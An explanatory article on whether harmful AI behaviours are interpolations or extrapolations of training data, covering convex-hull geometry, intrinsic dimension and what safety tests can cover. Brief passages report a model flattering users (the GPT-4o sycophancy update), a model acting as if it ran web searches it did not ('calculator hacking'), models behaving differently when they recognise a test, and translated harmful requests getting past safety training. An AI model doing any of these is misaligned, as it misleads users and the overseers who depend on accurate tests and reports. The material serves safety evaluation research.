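# Whether harmful AI behaviours are interpolations or extrapolations, and what safety tests can cover

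## What interpolation, extrapolation and test coverage mean

Interpolation means estimating an unknown value between known examples, and extrapolation means estimating one beyond them. An engineer who has measured how far a beam bends under loads of one and three tonnes interpolates when she estimates the bend at two tonnes, and extrapolates when she estimates it at ten. The second estimate is usually riskier, because the beam may crack before the load reaches ten tonnes.

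Machine-learning researchers adopted both words. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the function's outputs fit a set of examples, and people then use the function on inputs outside that set. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a "folk-theory" that such models are good at interpolation and poor at extrapolation. The distinction matters for AI safety because developers test a model on a limited number of inputs before release and must infer from the results how it will act on all the others. How far they can trust that inference depends on what the tests covered, and perhaps on whether harmful behaviour recombines the training data or goes beyond it.

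### Training, test and deployment

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt (the text supplied by a user or program), the model computes a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the choice is random, the same prompt can lead to different answers.

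A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of human text, and developers then train it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains a pretrained model on examples of ideal responses, then has it write answers, scores them with various reward signals, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. Safety training is the part of this later stage that teaches a model to refuse or avoid harm, and it is much smaller than pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), for instance, mixed safety examples into a general set of instructions and kept only a random half of the mixture, to keep the later stage small relative to pretraining.

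A distribution here is a population of possible inputs together with how often each one occurs. Training examples come from the training distribution, test inputs from the test distribution, and the inputs a released model receives in real use from the deployment distribution. Textbook theory often treats all three as the same. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) describes the usual assumption that training data and future data are independent samples from the same distribution. Samples are independent when drawing one does not affect which others are drawn, so ten rewordings of one question are not ten independent samples of what users ask.

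If the assumption holds, a model will perform about as well on future inputs as it did on the test, apart from random sampling variation. Belkin adopts the assumption for simplicity and acknowledges its significant limitations. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives a case where it fails. A model that correctly answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set, but real attacks and defences do not come from that set. A difference between two of these populations, most often test and deployment, is called distribution shift.

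### What a safety test consists of

Most safety tests of language models consist of a collection of prompts, the model's answers, a grader that decides whether each answer is harmful, and a count of the harmful answers. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) put 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, to eight openly available models and used another language model to judge whether each answer complied in an unsafe way. One of the eight, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, gave no unsafe answers to the 200 requests in their original English.

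A failure is an output or action that shows the harmful behaviour being tested, and a test with no observed failures has a clean result, like Olmo's. The failure rate is the share of independent trials, drawn from a stated distribution, that end in failure. The rate can change with the distribution, so Olmo's rate of zero on English HarmBench requests may not hold for everything people type into a chatbot.

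Neuwinger and colleagues took the most probable token at each step, which gives one fixed answer per prompt. If a test instead samples answers at random, each prompt has an elicitation probability, which is the chance that giving the model that prompt once produces a failure. A prompt with an elicitation probability of one in a thousand will look harmless on almost every try.

Coverage is how much of a stated space a test has examined. The space may consist of inputs, outputs, situations or kinds of failure, and a test can cover one of these well and another hardly at all. Testers can sample inputs at random, or they can search for inputs that cause failures, using optimisation or skilled effort. The second approach is called adversarial search, and its best-known form is red teaming, in which people or models act as attackers.

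### Four meanings of interpolation

An input can lie "between" or "beyond" others only if inputs are treated as points in space. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, is a list of 784 numbers, and so a point in 784-dimensional space. Authors use "interpolation" in four different senses for such points, and do not always say which one they mean.

The geometric meaning rests on the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains a set of points. On a flat sheet it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Every weighted average of the points lies in it, that is, every point

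x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α_N x_N,

where no weight α is negative and the weights add up to 1. For Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, a new input is a case of interpolation if it falls inside or on the boundary of the training data's convex hull, and of extrapolation if it does not. "Interpolation" and "extrapolation" have this hull sense below wherever no other is named.

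Belkin uses "interpolation" differently, to mean fitting the training data exactly, even where the data contain errors. That is, the model f satisfies f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every training example xᵢ with label yᵢ. This is a property of the model, and it doesn't determine where a new input lies relative to the training data. Balestriero and colleagues warn readers not to confuse this meaning with their own definition.

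Other authors use "interpolation" to mean that an input is close to the training data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, describes a model as interpolating when its input is "similar to what it learned from the training set", and *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) likewise associates interpolation with regions where training data are dense. Closeness is a matter of degree and depends on how one measures distance. This is easy for points on a plane but much less obvious for two paragraphs of text.

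Lastly, interpolation can mean that the new input comes from the training distribution. In one experiment in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026), the training data and the interpolation tests both used inputs between 0 and 1 on every coordinate, while the "strong extrapolation" tests used inputs between 1.3 and 2. For language, *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts only the token sequences that occurred in pretraining as familiar, and notes that a model in use almost never meets one of these exactly. Nearly every prompt is an extrapolation by this standard, so the paper also measures how far a prompt lies from the nearest training sequence.

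An example shows how the senses differ. Suppose a process picks points on a plane. It nearly always picks a random point on a circle of radius 1, but once in a million picks it produces a point at distance 5 from the centre. The training set is a hundred picks, all of them on the circle. Now consider three new points.

| New point | Inside the convex hull? | Close to a training example? | From the training distribution? |
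|---|---|---|---|
| The centre of the circle | Yes | No (distance 1 from all of them) | No |
| A fresh pick on the circle | No | Yes (about 0.03 on average) | Yes |
| The one-in-a-million pick | No | No (at least 4) | Yes |

The fresh pick falls just outside the hull, because the hull of points on a circle is a polygon whose straight edges cut inside the curve. Nobody would expect a model to have trouble with it. The centre is as deep inside the hull as a point can be, but it is far from every training example. The table has no column for Belkin's sense, because a model could fit all hundred training points exactly and still do anything at the three new ones. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, uses the same two mismatches, points inside the hull but far from the training data and points outside it but near the data,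 to argue that the hull is the wrong criterion.

In two dimensions, the hull test at least sorts points into two sizeable groups, but in hundreds of dimensions almost every new input falls outside the hull. Part of the resulting dispute is about intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe where the data lie. The points on the circle in the picture have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because an angle is enough to locate each of them, even though the plane has two dimensions.

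Asking only whether an input comes from the training distribution can also be too coarse. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a network that learns to recognise forks. If it is trained on forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork falls into a gap within the data. If it is trained on forks with three to five tines, a six-tined fork is just outside the data in its number of tines but ordinary in all other respects. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a glass table, is far outside the data in several respects. All of these tests are out of distribution, but one would not expect the same error rate on each.

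### Hyperpolation

The training forks in that example differed in their number of tines. But Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, considers how to generalise along a dimension in which the data do not vary at all. Suppose the training points all lie on one straight line across a plane. Generalising to a new point on the line between two of them is interpolation, and generalising to one further along the line is extrapolation. A new point off the line is neither between the training points nor past them, and Ord calls generalising to it hyperpolation.

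Ord's exact definition uses the affine hull, which is made of weighted sums like the convex hull, except that the weights can be negative or larger than 1 as long as they still add up to 1. For points on a line, the affine hull is the whole infinite line. Ord classifies a point inside the convex hull as interpolation, a point outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull as extrapolation, and a point outside both as hyperpolation. Balestriero and colleagues have only two categories and would call everything outside the convex hull extrapolation.

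It may seem that data on a line can tell us nothing about the rest of the plane. Ord's main example is a wavy curve with the formula cos(√(x² + 400)). Since 400 is 20², the curve is what one gets by slicing through the surface cos(√(x² + y²)) at y = 20, and that surface is a circular ripple, like the one a pebble makes in a pond. The whole ripple has a simpler formula than the slice, which is a reason to guess that the ripple is what lies off the line. It remains a guess. Infinitely many surfaces contain the same curve, and the data alone do not choose among them. (Strictly, that is true of interpolation and extrapolation as well, and Ord says so.)

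In safety training, the language of the request could be a dimension without variation. If every refusal example involved a request in English, refusing a request in any other language would be hyperpolation, at least by analogy.

### New relative to which data

Whether a behaviour or an input is new depends on which body of data it is compared with. A harmful request in Thai may be familiar from pretraining, which included Thai text and text about the harmful subject, but lie outside safety training, which was mostly in English. It may also be absent from the test, if the testers wrote only in English. So even after the meanings of "interpolation" and "extrapolation" are settled, the model's answer can be an interpolation relative to one body of data and an extrapolation relative to another.

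Neuwinger and colleagues tested for a gap of this kind by translating their English requests into 59 other languages. Olmo had a clean result on the English originals but gave unsafe answers to 13.7% of the translated requests on average, which an English-only test would have missed. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct showed the opposite pattern, giving unsafe answers to 13.0% of the English originals and only 5.3% of the translations, so one cannot assume that a model is less safe wherever it had little safety training.

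### How a failure escapes a test

A model can pass a test and still fail in use because the test had too few samples, because the test inputs were unlike those the model receives in use, or because nobody measured that kind of failure.

The simplest case is a test with too few samples. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a method that takes real users' past conversations and replays them with an unreleased model, so that the test inputs closely resemble real ones. They point out that even then, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a test of 1 million. The chance is roughly one in ten. More of the same testing would help here, if it were affordable.

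Adding test prompts does not help if they are unlike the inputs in use. A million more English prompts would not have exposed Olmo's failures in translation. Williams and colleagues note that developers commonly test on handwritten, synthetic or deliberately difficult prompts. These are useful for stress-testing, but the failure rate on them can be higher or lower than the rate in ordinary traffic. Test inputs can also differ from real ones in ways that the model can detect. A model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness, and a model that has it may act differently under test.

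The remaining possibility is that the failure is visible during testing but nobody measures it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. Before the release, its standard evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it released the update anyway.

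Williams and colleagues describe a less obvious case, which they call "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI was not tracking this behaviour at the time, and a grader that looks for disallowed content would not be expected to flag it. In a later reconstruction, Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of replayed conversations for both known and unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour would have revealed it before release.

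## Why new inputs almost always fall outside the training data's convex hull

In October 2021, Balestriero and colleagues argued that interpolation "almost surely never happens" in any dataset with more than about 100 dimensions. They were disputing the common explanation that modern machine learning works because models interpolate their training data well. If interpolation means handling inputs inside the training data's convex hull, that explanation cannot be right if almost no input a model receives in use falls there.

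Parts of the claim appeared in earlier papers. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) pointed out in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* that a dataset with fewer examples than dimensions spans only a flat slice of the space, with no volume, so a new input almost surely falls outside it. Similarly, two points in a room span only a line, and a third point almost never lands exactly on it. Yousefzadeh (2021) then reported in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* that every test image in two standard collections lay outside the hull of the training images, even though both collections have many more images than dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues made this into a general claim, supported by a theorem, simulations and their own measurements. The theorem needs a correction, which makes the claim stronger.

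As Barbiero and colleagues explain, a computer can test whether a new point is inside the hull by looking for weights that make it a weighted average of the training points. This is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly, and it avoids constructing the hull, which would be hopeless in high dimensions. If no such weights exist, the point is outside, and some flat cut through the space separates it from all the training data. The mathematical argument works by finding such a cut.

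### Most of the volume is near the surface

In a simple case, the training examples and new inputs are all drawn uniformly and independently from a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Real data do not look like this, but we can do the whole calculation for this case.

Shrinking a ball to a fraction r of its radius multiplies its volume by r^d, because each of its d dimensions shrinks by the same factor. In two dimensions, the outermost 1% of the radius holds about 2% of the area. In 100 dimensions, it holds 63% of the volume, and half of all points lie more than 0.993 of the radius from the centre. A typical new point is therefore very close to the surface, where a hyperplane can easily separate it from the other points.

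Suppose the new point is at distance r from the centre. A flat slice through that point, at right angles to the line from the centre, cuts off a cap on the side away from the centre. If the cap contains no training point, all the training data lie on the other side of the slice. Their hull does too, so the new point is outside it.

The cap fits inside a smaller ball centred on the new point with radius √(1 − r²), so it holds at most (1 − r²)^(d/2) of the larger ball's volume. For a point at distance 0.993 in 100 dimensions, this bound is about 10^-93.

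This gives a limit on what N training points can achieve. Choose any distance s between 0 and 1. A new point lies within s of the centre with probability s^d, and we can generously count all such points as inside the hull. Any other new point has a cap holding at most (1 − s²)^(d/2) of the volume, and the chance that at least one of the N training points lands in it is at most N times as much. So

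chance that a new point is inside the hull ≤ s^d + N(1 − s²)^(d/2).

Each choice of s gives a minimum N for the chance to reach one half. With s^d set to one quarter, N must be at least 300 in 10 dimensions, about 190 million in 20, and more than 10^77 in 100. This minimum grows faster than exponentially with d, because s moves towards 1 as d grows, which shrinks the caps further.

### What Bárány and Füredi proved

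Balestriero and colleagues give a much smaller number. Their Theorem 1 covers Gaussian data, where each coordinate follows an independent bell curve, and sets a threshold of N = 2^(d/2)/d. As d grows, the chance that a new point is inside the hull supposedly tends to 0 if N is below the threshold and to 1 if N is above it. At d = 100, the threshold is about 10^13. They credit the theorem to Bárány and Füredi's *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (1988).

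That paper answers a different question. Bárány and Füredi drew points uniformly from a ball and asked when all of them are corners of their own hull, so that no point lies inside the hull of the others. Such points are in convex position. The cap formula gives a rough idea of where the threshold comes from. The hull of N points reaches out to about the distance r at which a cap holds one point on average, so that N(1 − r²)^(d/2) = 1. The deepest of the N points lies at about the distance r at which N·r^d = 1. Convex position fails when the hull reaches out as far as the deepest point, and the two distances coincide when r² = 1/2 and N = 2^(d/2). (The precise statement differs from this by powers of d.)

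So convex position fails once even one of the N points is exceptionally deep and falls inside the hull of the others. A new input is usually not that deep, and the hull has to extend almost to the ball's surface to contain a typical one. With 10^13 training points in a 100-dimensional ball, the inequality above (with s = 0.8) gives a chance of less than one in a billion that a new input falls inside the hull.

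In *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019) worked out the threshold for a ball. If the number of training points N grows with the dimension d like (d/2x)^(d/2), for some fixed positive x, the hull's expected share of the ball's volume tends to e^(-x). This share is also the chance that the hull contains a new point drawn uniformly from the ball. With x = 1, about (d/2)^(d/2) training points give a chance of about 37%.

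The theorem is also wrong for the Gaussian data to which it refers. Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018), in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes*, give a threshold of about e^(d/2) for that case, in line with an earlier result by Pivovarov. The statement of Balestriero and colleagues is thus half right. Below 2^(d/2)/d, new points do fall outside the hull, but they go on doing so far above it. Their own simulations hint at the problem. In seven dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues needed about 250 Gaussian training points for an even chance of interpolation, while the formula in the theorem gives fewer than two. (A threshold for large d need not be accurate at d = 7, but fewer than eight points in seven dimensions do not even enclose a volume.)

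The table gives the corrected thresholds. Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid proved the one for the cube, and *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) lists it alongside the others.

| Source of the points | Training points needed to contain a new one | At d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian distribution | about e^(d/2) | 5 × 10^21 |
| Solid cube | about 2.14^d | 10^33 |
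| Ball | about (d/2)^(d/2) | 10^85 |

These formulas are limits for large d, so the numbers in the last column are approximate. The numbers also differ enormously from one another, and none of them applies directly to photographs or text.

The number of samples needed to cover a new point grows at least exponentially with dimension for a much wider class of distributions. Chakraborti and colleagues proved this for symmetric log-concave distributions on bounded convex regions. Roughly, a log-concave distribution has a single hump and thin tails; uniform distributions on a ball or cube are examples. *Moments of the Cramér transform of log-concave probability measures* (2025) established a single lower threshold that applies to all log-concave distributions and is asymptotically the best possible. Real data need not be log-concave, which is one reason to measure them as well.

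### Which dimension counts

One objection is that real data do not fill the space they are recorded in. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static, and photographs may vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Perhaps the formulas should therefore use the number of ways the data vary, called the intrinsic dimension, instead of the number of pixels.

Balestriero and colleagues simulated data with an intrinsic dimension of only 1, using points from a path around a simplex (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three, and so on). As the number of dimensions rose from two to seven, the training set still had to grow about as fast as for Gaussian data that filled the whole space. They also placed four-dimensional Gaussian data in a flat subspace of a space with five, six or seven dimensions. The extra dimensions did not change the number of training points needed.

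They concluded that the relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat subspace containing all the data. This is because a point lies in the hull only if it is a weighted average of the data points. If the data lie on a flat sheet, so does every weighted average of them, and the weights only have to reproduce a new point's coordinates within the sheet. If the data lie on a curve that bends into a new direction, the weights must also reproduce the point's coordinate in that direction, and each further direction adds another condition.

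Simulations in at most seven dimensions showed the exponential growth for the path, but the pattern doesn't hold for all curved data. On the circle in the earlier example, a new point is never inside the hull of the others, however many there are.

### Measurements on images

For real data, Balestriero and colleagues used three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs, with about a million training images and 150,528 dimensions per picture in their experiments). They measured the proportion of test images that lay inside the hull of the training images, first using a few pixels and then more. In one version they used only a patch from the centre of each picture and gradually enlarged it. In the other they blurred the whole picture and sampled it at more and more points.

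In both versions and all three collections, the proportion inside the hull fell roughly exponentially as the number of dimensions grew. It was already negligible by 147 dimensions, where the tests stopped, which is 19% of an MNIST image and less than 1% of an ImageNet one. Testing more dimensions was unnecessary because adding coordinates can never bring an outside point into the hull. If a weighted average of training images reproduces an image on all its pixels, it also reproduces it on any selection of them, so an image that is outside the hull on 147 pixels is also outside on the complete picture.

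A neural network transforms an image through a series of layers, each of which represents it as a new list of numbers, known as features or an embedding. Test images might lie inside the training data's hull when represented by these features, even if they lie outside it when represented by raw pixels. Balestriero and colleagues took the features computed by ResNet18, an image-recognition network already trained on ImageNet, and picked 10, 20 or 30 of them at random. The table shows the percentage of test images inside the hull and how much it varied between selections.

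| Collection | 10 coordinates | 20 coordinates | 30 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95 ± 2 | 52 ± 17 | 14 ± 12 |
| CIFAR | 92 ± 2 | 21 ± 8 | 0 ± 0 |
| ImageNet | 90 ± 2 | 26 ± 3 | 1 ± 0 |

Nearly all test images fall inside the training data's convex hull on 10 coordinates of the trained network's features, but almost none do on 30. The same network with random, untrained weights gave similar results on 10 coordinates and 0 to 3% on 30. For CIFAR and ImageNet, a random projection of the pixels to 30 numbers kept more test images inside the hull (15% and 22%) than the trained features did. Training had evidently not arranged the features so that new images would fall between old ones, at least on 30 coordinates. The main objection to drawing much from these results is that they don't show whether a model relies on a still smaller set of directions, in which it does interpolate.

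Yousefzadeh found that the farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull in pixel space. Two training images were 4,838 units apart on average, and the hull was 13,621 units across. The distances are therefore not negligible, but the test images are still fairly close to the hull. When he shuffled the pixel values at random, the distances became orders of magnitude larger. He calls classifying the test images a moderate extrapolation and contrasts it with asking a model trained on shoes to find tumours in a liver scan, although the hull test puts both tasks in the same category.

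### What follows about generalisation

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside or outside the hull does not indicate how well a model generalises, that is, how well it performs on inputs it was not trained on. Image classifiers get most test images right, yet in high dimensions practically all test images are outside the hull, whether the classifier gets them right or wrong. Being outside the hull therefore cannot be used to predict which inputs will cause trouble. Balestriero and colleagues suggest that researchers look for a better geometric definition of extrapolation that does correlate with performance.

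They argue that extrapolation in this sense is not necessarily something to avoid, since models that match or beat people on some tasks are extrapolating all the time. They do not conclude that models fail on new inputs, but the result doesn't show that models can handle every new input either. It also doesn't affect the statistics of a test on randomly sampled inputs, which depend on how the inputs were sampled and not on their position relative to the hull.

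In *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, Yousefzadeh (2022) moved each CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest point of the training hull in pixel space. A classifier that was right on more than 90% of the original images was right on only 33% of the moved ones. The drop is not very surprising, because the moved images are blends of training pictures, often from the wrong classes, and look visibly different from the originals. But it shows that interpolation isn't always easier than extrapolation, since points on the hull can be much harder for a model to classify than real photographs outside it.

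He then repeated the procedure with the 64 features in the network's last hidden layer. All the test images were outside the hull there too, but moving them onto it did not change the accuracy. For 78.3% of them, the hull was nearer than the closest decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes, so they were not far enough outside the hull to affect the answer. This suggests that distances in a model's own features are more informative than a yes-or-no hull test, though the evidence comes from one small network and one set of images.

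The hull may still be useful when there are few dimensions. A table with five columns can have plenty of new rows both inside and outside it, so the distinction carries some information. Barbiero and colleagues studied 109 classification datasets with between 2 and 3,758 features, and found it helpful to separate test points inside the hull from those outside when assessing generalisation. They expect predictions outside it to be less reliable in most practical cases. Yet they also found only weak associations between a dataset's dimensionality and how well models generalised on it. If leaving the hull were what makes models fail, we would expect them to do much worse on high-dimensional datasets.

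### What changes for text

Pixels vary almost continuously, so a blend of two photographs is still a picture. Text is discrete, with no token halfway between "cat" and "seven", so we have to choose a way of turning text into numbers before we can define its convex hull.

The simplest way to represent a prompt as a point is to give every token in the vocabulary a coordinate at each position in the prompt, which is 1 if the token is at that position and 0 otherwise. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a prompt of 1,000 tokens becomes a list of 100 million zeros and ones. Every such prompt is a corner of a cube with 100 million dimensions.

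No corner of a cube lies in the hull of the other corners. An average of zeros and ones is exactly 0 or exactly 1 only if every number that receives any weight already has that value. This has to hold at every coordinate, so only a copy of the prompt can receive any weight. A prompt is therefore inside the hull only if the training data contains an identical prompt. One that differs from every training prompt by even a comma is outside, just as a page of random characters would be. Interpolation is impossible for images because it would need too much data, but for new text in this form it is impossible by definition.

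Cubes also show how misleading a hull's volume can be when data are discrete. Chakraborti and colleagues cite a result by Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid that, when d is large, the hull of slightly more than 1.213^d randomly chosen corners fills almost the whole volume of a d-dimensional cube. In 100 dimensions that is a few hundred million corners out of about 10^30. The hull then contains nearly all of the solid cube but none of the remaining corners, even though only corners represent actual inputs.

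Balestriero and colleagues also applied eight popular methods for drawing high-dimensional data on a flat page to the corners of a cube. In the pictures, many corners appeared to lie among the others, although each one is outside the hull of the rest. Researchers often plot collections of texts with such methods, so a prompt that appears in the middle of a cluster may not be an interpolation in the hull sense.

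A language model's first step is to replace the zeros and ones for each token with an embedding, a learned list of numbers in which related tokens can lie close together. Swapping a word for a near-synonym may then move a prompt only slightly, so distances become more meaningful. Embeddings improve the hull test less. If no token's embedding lies in the hull of the other tokens' embeddings, as one would expect of randomly placed points in a space with many dimensions, the argument about corners applies again at every position, and only an exact copy of a training prompt counts as an interpolation. Later layers mix information from the whole prompt, and whether a new prompt falls inside the hull there depends on which layer, and which directions within it, one examines.

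## Whether models interpolate in the spaces they learn

A hidden layer may have hundreds of units and still vary in only a few independent ways. Bonnasse-Gahot based his reply to Balestriero and colleagues on this possibility. He accepts that new images fall outside the training data's hull when each image is represented by its pixels or by unit activations, but he argues that both representations have far more dimensions than the network uses.

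His simplest example has two artificial neurons that respond to a single quantity x. Each neuron responds most strongly at its own preferred value, and its response falls off in a bell curve on either side. The training set has two values of x, and the test values all lie between them, so every test value is an interpolation on the line of x values.

We can instead describe each input by the two neurons' responses. Suppose one neuron responds most strongly at x = 0 and the other at x = 1, each with strength exp(−(x − c)²/2), where c is the value at which it peaks. Training inputs at x = 0 and x = 1 then give the response pairs (1, 0.61) and (0.61, 1). The hull of these two points is the straight segment between them, with its midpoint at (0.80, 0.80). But the input x = 0.5 gives (0.88, 0.88), which is off the segment. As x goes from 0 to 1, the responses follow a curve that touches the segment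 only at its ends, so every test input is now an extrapolation, even though only the coordinates have changed.

### Compressing a 128-unit layer

To look for such a hidden x in real networks, Bonnasse-Gahot trained small image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 units in its last hidden layer. He froze each network and trained an autoencoder on that layer's activations. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input through a narrow layer, the bottleneck, and learns to reconstruct the input from it. His bottlenecks had 2, 4, 8 or 16 units, and training minimised the mean squared error of the reconstructed activations. The autoencoder never received the class labels.

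He then passed the rebuilt activations to the original network's output layer and measured accuracy on the test images. If the bottleneck is too narrow, it loses information and accuracy falls. Once it is wide enough, accuracy should return to its original level and stay there. On artificial data with a known intrinsic dimension, accuracy levelled off when the bottleneck's width matched that dimension.

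The image classifiers kept their accuracy with a bottleneck of 8 or even 4 units, and the more accurate networks needed fewer units. Almost all test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images in bottlenecks of up to 8 units, and about half did at 16. Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that, by Balestriero and colleagues' own definition, these networks mostly interpolate.

The share of new images inside the hull is weaker evidence than it seems. With so few dimensions, most new images fall inside the hull even if the network has learned nothing, as Balestriero and colleagues showed by testing an untrained network. The finding that a handful of coordinates contained nearly all the information needed for classification is more informative.

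### Why both sides can be right

Yousefzadeh had looked for a low-dimensional space of this kind and reported "no trace" of one. His test images were outside the hull both in the 64 features mentioned earlier and in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. In pixel space, even the farthest test image was only about a quarter of the hull's diameter from the hull. The nearest point of the hull was typically a blend of a few training images (26 in one example) and could be much closer to the test image than any single training image.

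These results would conflict only if both authors had measured the same space. Yousefzadeh used the 64 features directly, and a hull in that space contains only weighted averages of the training points. Bonnasse-Gahot's autoencoder could follow a curved surface and flatten it. An image can be outside the hull in the 64 features but inside the hull in the flattened coordinates, as x = 0.5 was in the two-neuron example. So Yousefzadeh's measurements do not rule out a curved low-dimensional surface. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* also concludes that both accounts are probably right.

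The same work describes an experiment in which the psychologist Gary Marcus trained a network to copy even numbers. It succeeded on nearby even numbers but gave nonsensical answers for odd ones. On the number line, 7 is between 6 and 8, but every even number ends in 0 in binary, so a network that receives numbers as binary digits needs what Ord calls hyperpolation to handle an odd one. Whether an input lies "between" the training examples depends on how the network represents it, which may not be how we would.

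### What compression can hide

Bonnasse-Gahot judged whether the bottleneck was wide enough by overall accuracy. On 10,000 test images, a change of one percentage point is 100 images, and those might be the ones a safety evaluator cares about. An autoencoder trained on mean squared error also tends to preserve the directions in which activations vary most. Dropping a direction in which ordinary inputs barely vary adds almost nothing to its error, even if a rare harmful input would lie far out in that direction. After compression, such an input could end up among the ordinary ones and be wrongly classed as an interpolation.

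Some evidence suggests that this matters in language models. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how a model's internal state changes from one layer to the next. Inputs that induce misbehaviour stood out most in directions where normal inputs vary little. This is a reason not to treat a compressed space as a complete description of a model, though it doesn't show that Bonnasse-Gahot's autoencoders discarded anything important.

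Both authors also studied small image classifiers. A network that only has to choose among ten classes can ignore most of what is in a picture, but a language model has to keep track of much more to predict the next word, so we may learn little about chatbots from a bottleneck of eight units.

### Distance as a predictor of errors

Bonnasse-Gahot's other main finding depends less on the autoencoder. With 16 units in the bottleneck, enough test images fell inside and outside the hull to compare the two groups. He fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict whether the network classified an image correctly. Distance to the nearest training image was the main predictor, and being inside the hull had no reliable effect across networks. Correctly classified images were also closer to the training data in the original 128 dimensions. The main exception was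 one family of networks that did poorly on CIFAR-10, for which some distance measures did not show this pattern.

Distance also depends on the choice of space. In *Over-parameterization* (2022), Yousefzadeh notes that two images can be close in pixels but far apart in a network's features, and vice versa. Most later work therefore uses features, often with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the data's average, scaled by the data's usual spread in each direction. A deviation of 2 where the data typically vary by 0.1 counts as 20, while a deviation of 5 where they vary by 10 counts as 0.5. Unlike the autoencoder, the Mahalanobis distance gives weight to directions in which ordinary inputs hardly vary.

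*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that no such distance can reliably identify inputs from outside the training distribution. The researchers trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537 at telling the dogs from familiar images, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it gave them overlapping features, and no measure of distance can recover a difference that the features do not contain.

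Irrelevant directions caused further errors. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions for one set of unfamiliar images, scores rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But those directions could make detection worse on another set, so an evaluator would need to know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that distance works well for images from an obviously different domain and less well for subtler changes. A large distance is therefore a useful warning, but an input can be unfamiliar even when its distance is small.

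### How many dimensions language models use

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations in 28 openly available language models. Their estimates rise towards the middle layers and then fall. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak estimates of about 19 to 22 for six models whose layers were 768 to 2,048 units wide.

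A common method for estimating intrinsic dimension compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the data have intrinsic dimension d and are spread evenly at small scales, the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller exceeds m with probability m^(-d). The median ratio is then 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.0007 in 1,000, so in high dimensions the estimate depends on tiny differences between the two distances.

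*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that estimates of intrinsic dimension do not track the true dimension. A typical network layer can stretch the distance between two points only by a limited factor, so it can fold or flatten a surface but cannot raise its intrinsic dimension. Yet the estimates rise in the early layers, including in Llama, Mistral and Pythia language models. They are also far too low when the true dimension is high.

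There are finitely many text prompts of any given length, so strictly speaking they form a set of dimension zero. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the published estimates of dimension instead reflect how evenly the activations' variation is spread over different directions. We therefore can't put an estimate of "about 20" into the formulas for convex hulls and conclude that language models interpolate.

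Nobody appears to have repeated Bonnasse-Gahot's full experiment on a large language model. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) nevertheless predicts that language models will "fail catastrophically" on tasks that need parameter combinations outside the hull of their training examples, and it locates this hull in the space of token embeddings. But almost any new prompt is likely to be outside the hull in that space, and models answer many new prompts correctly.

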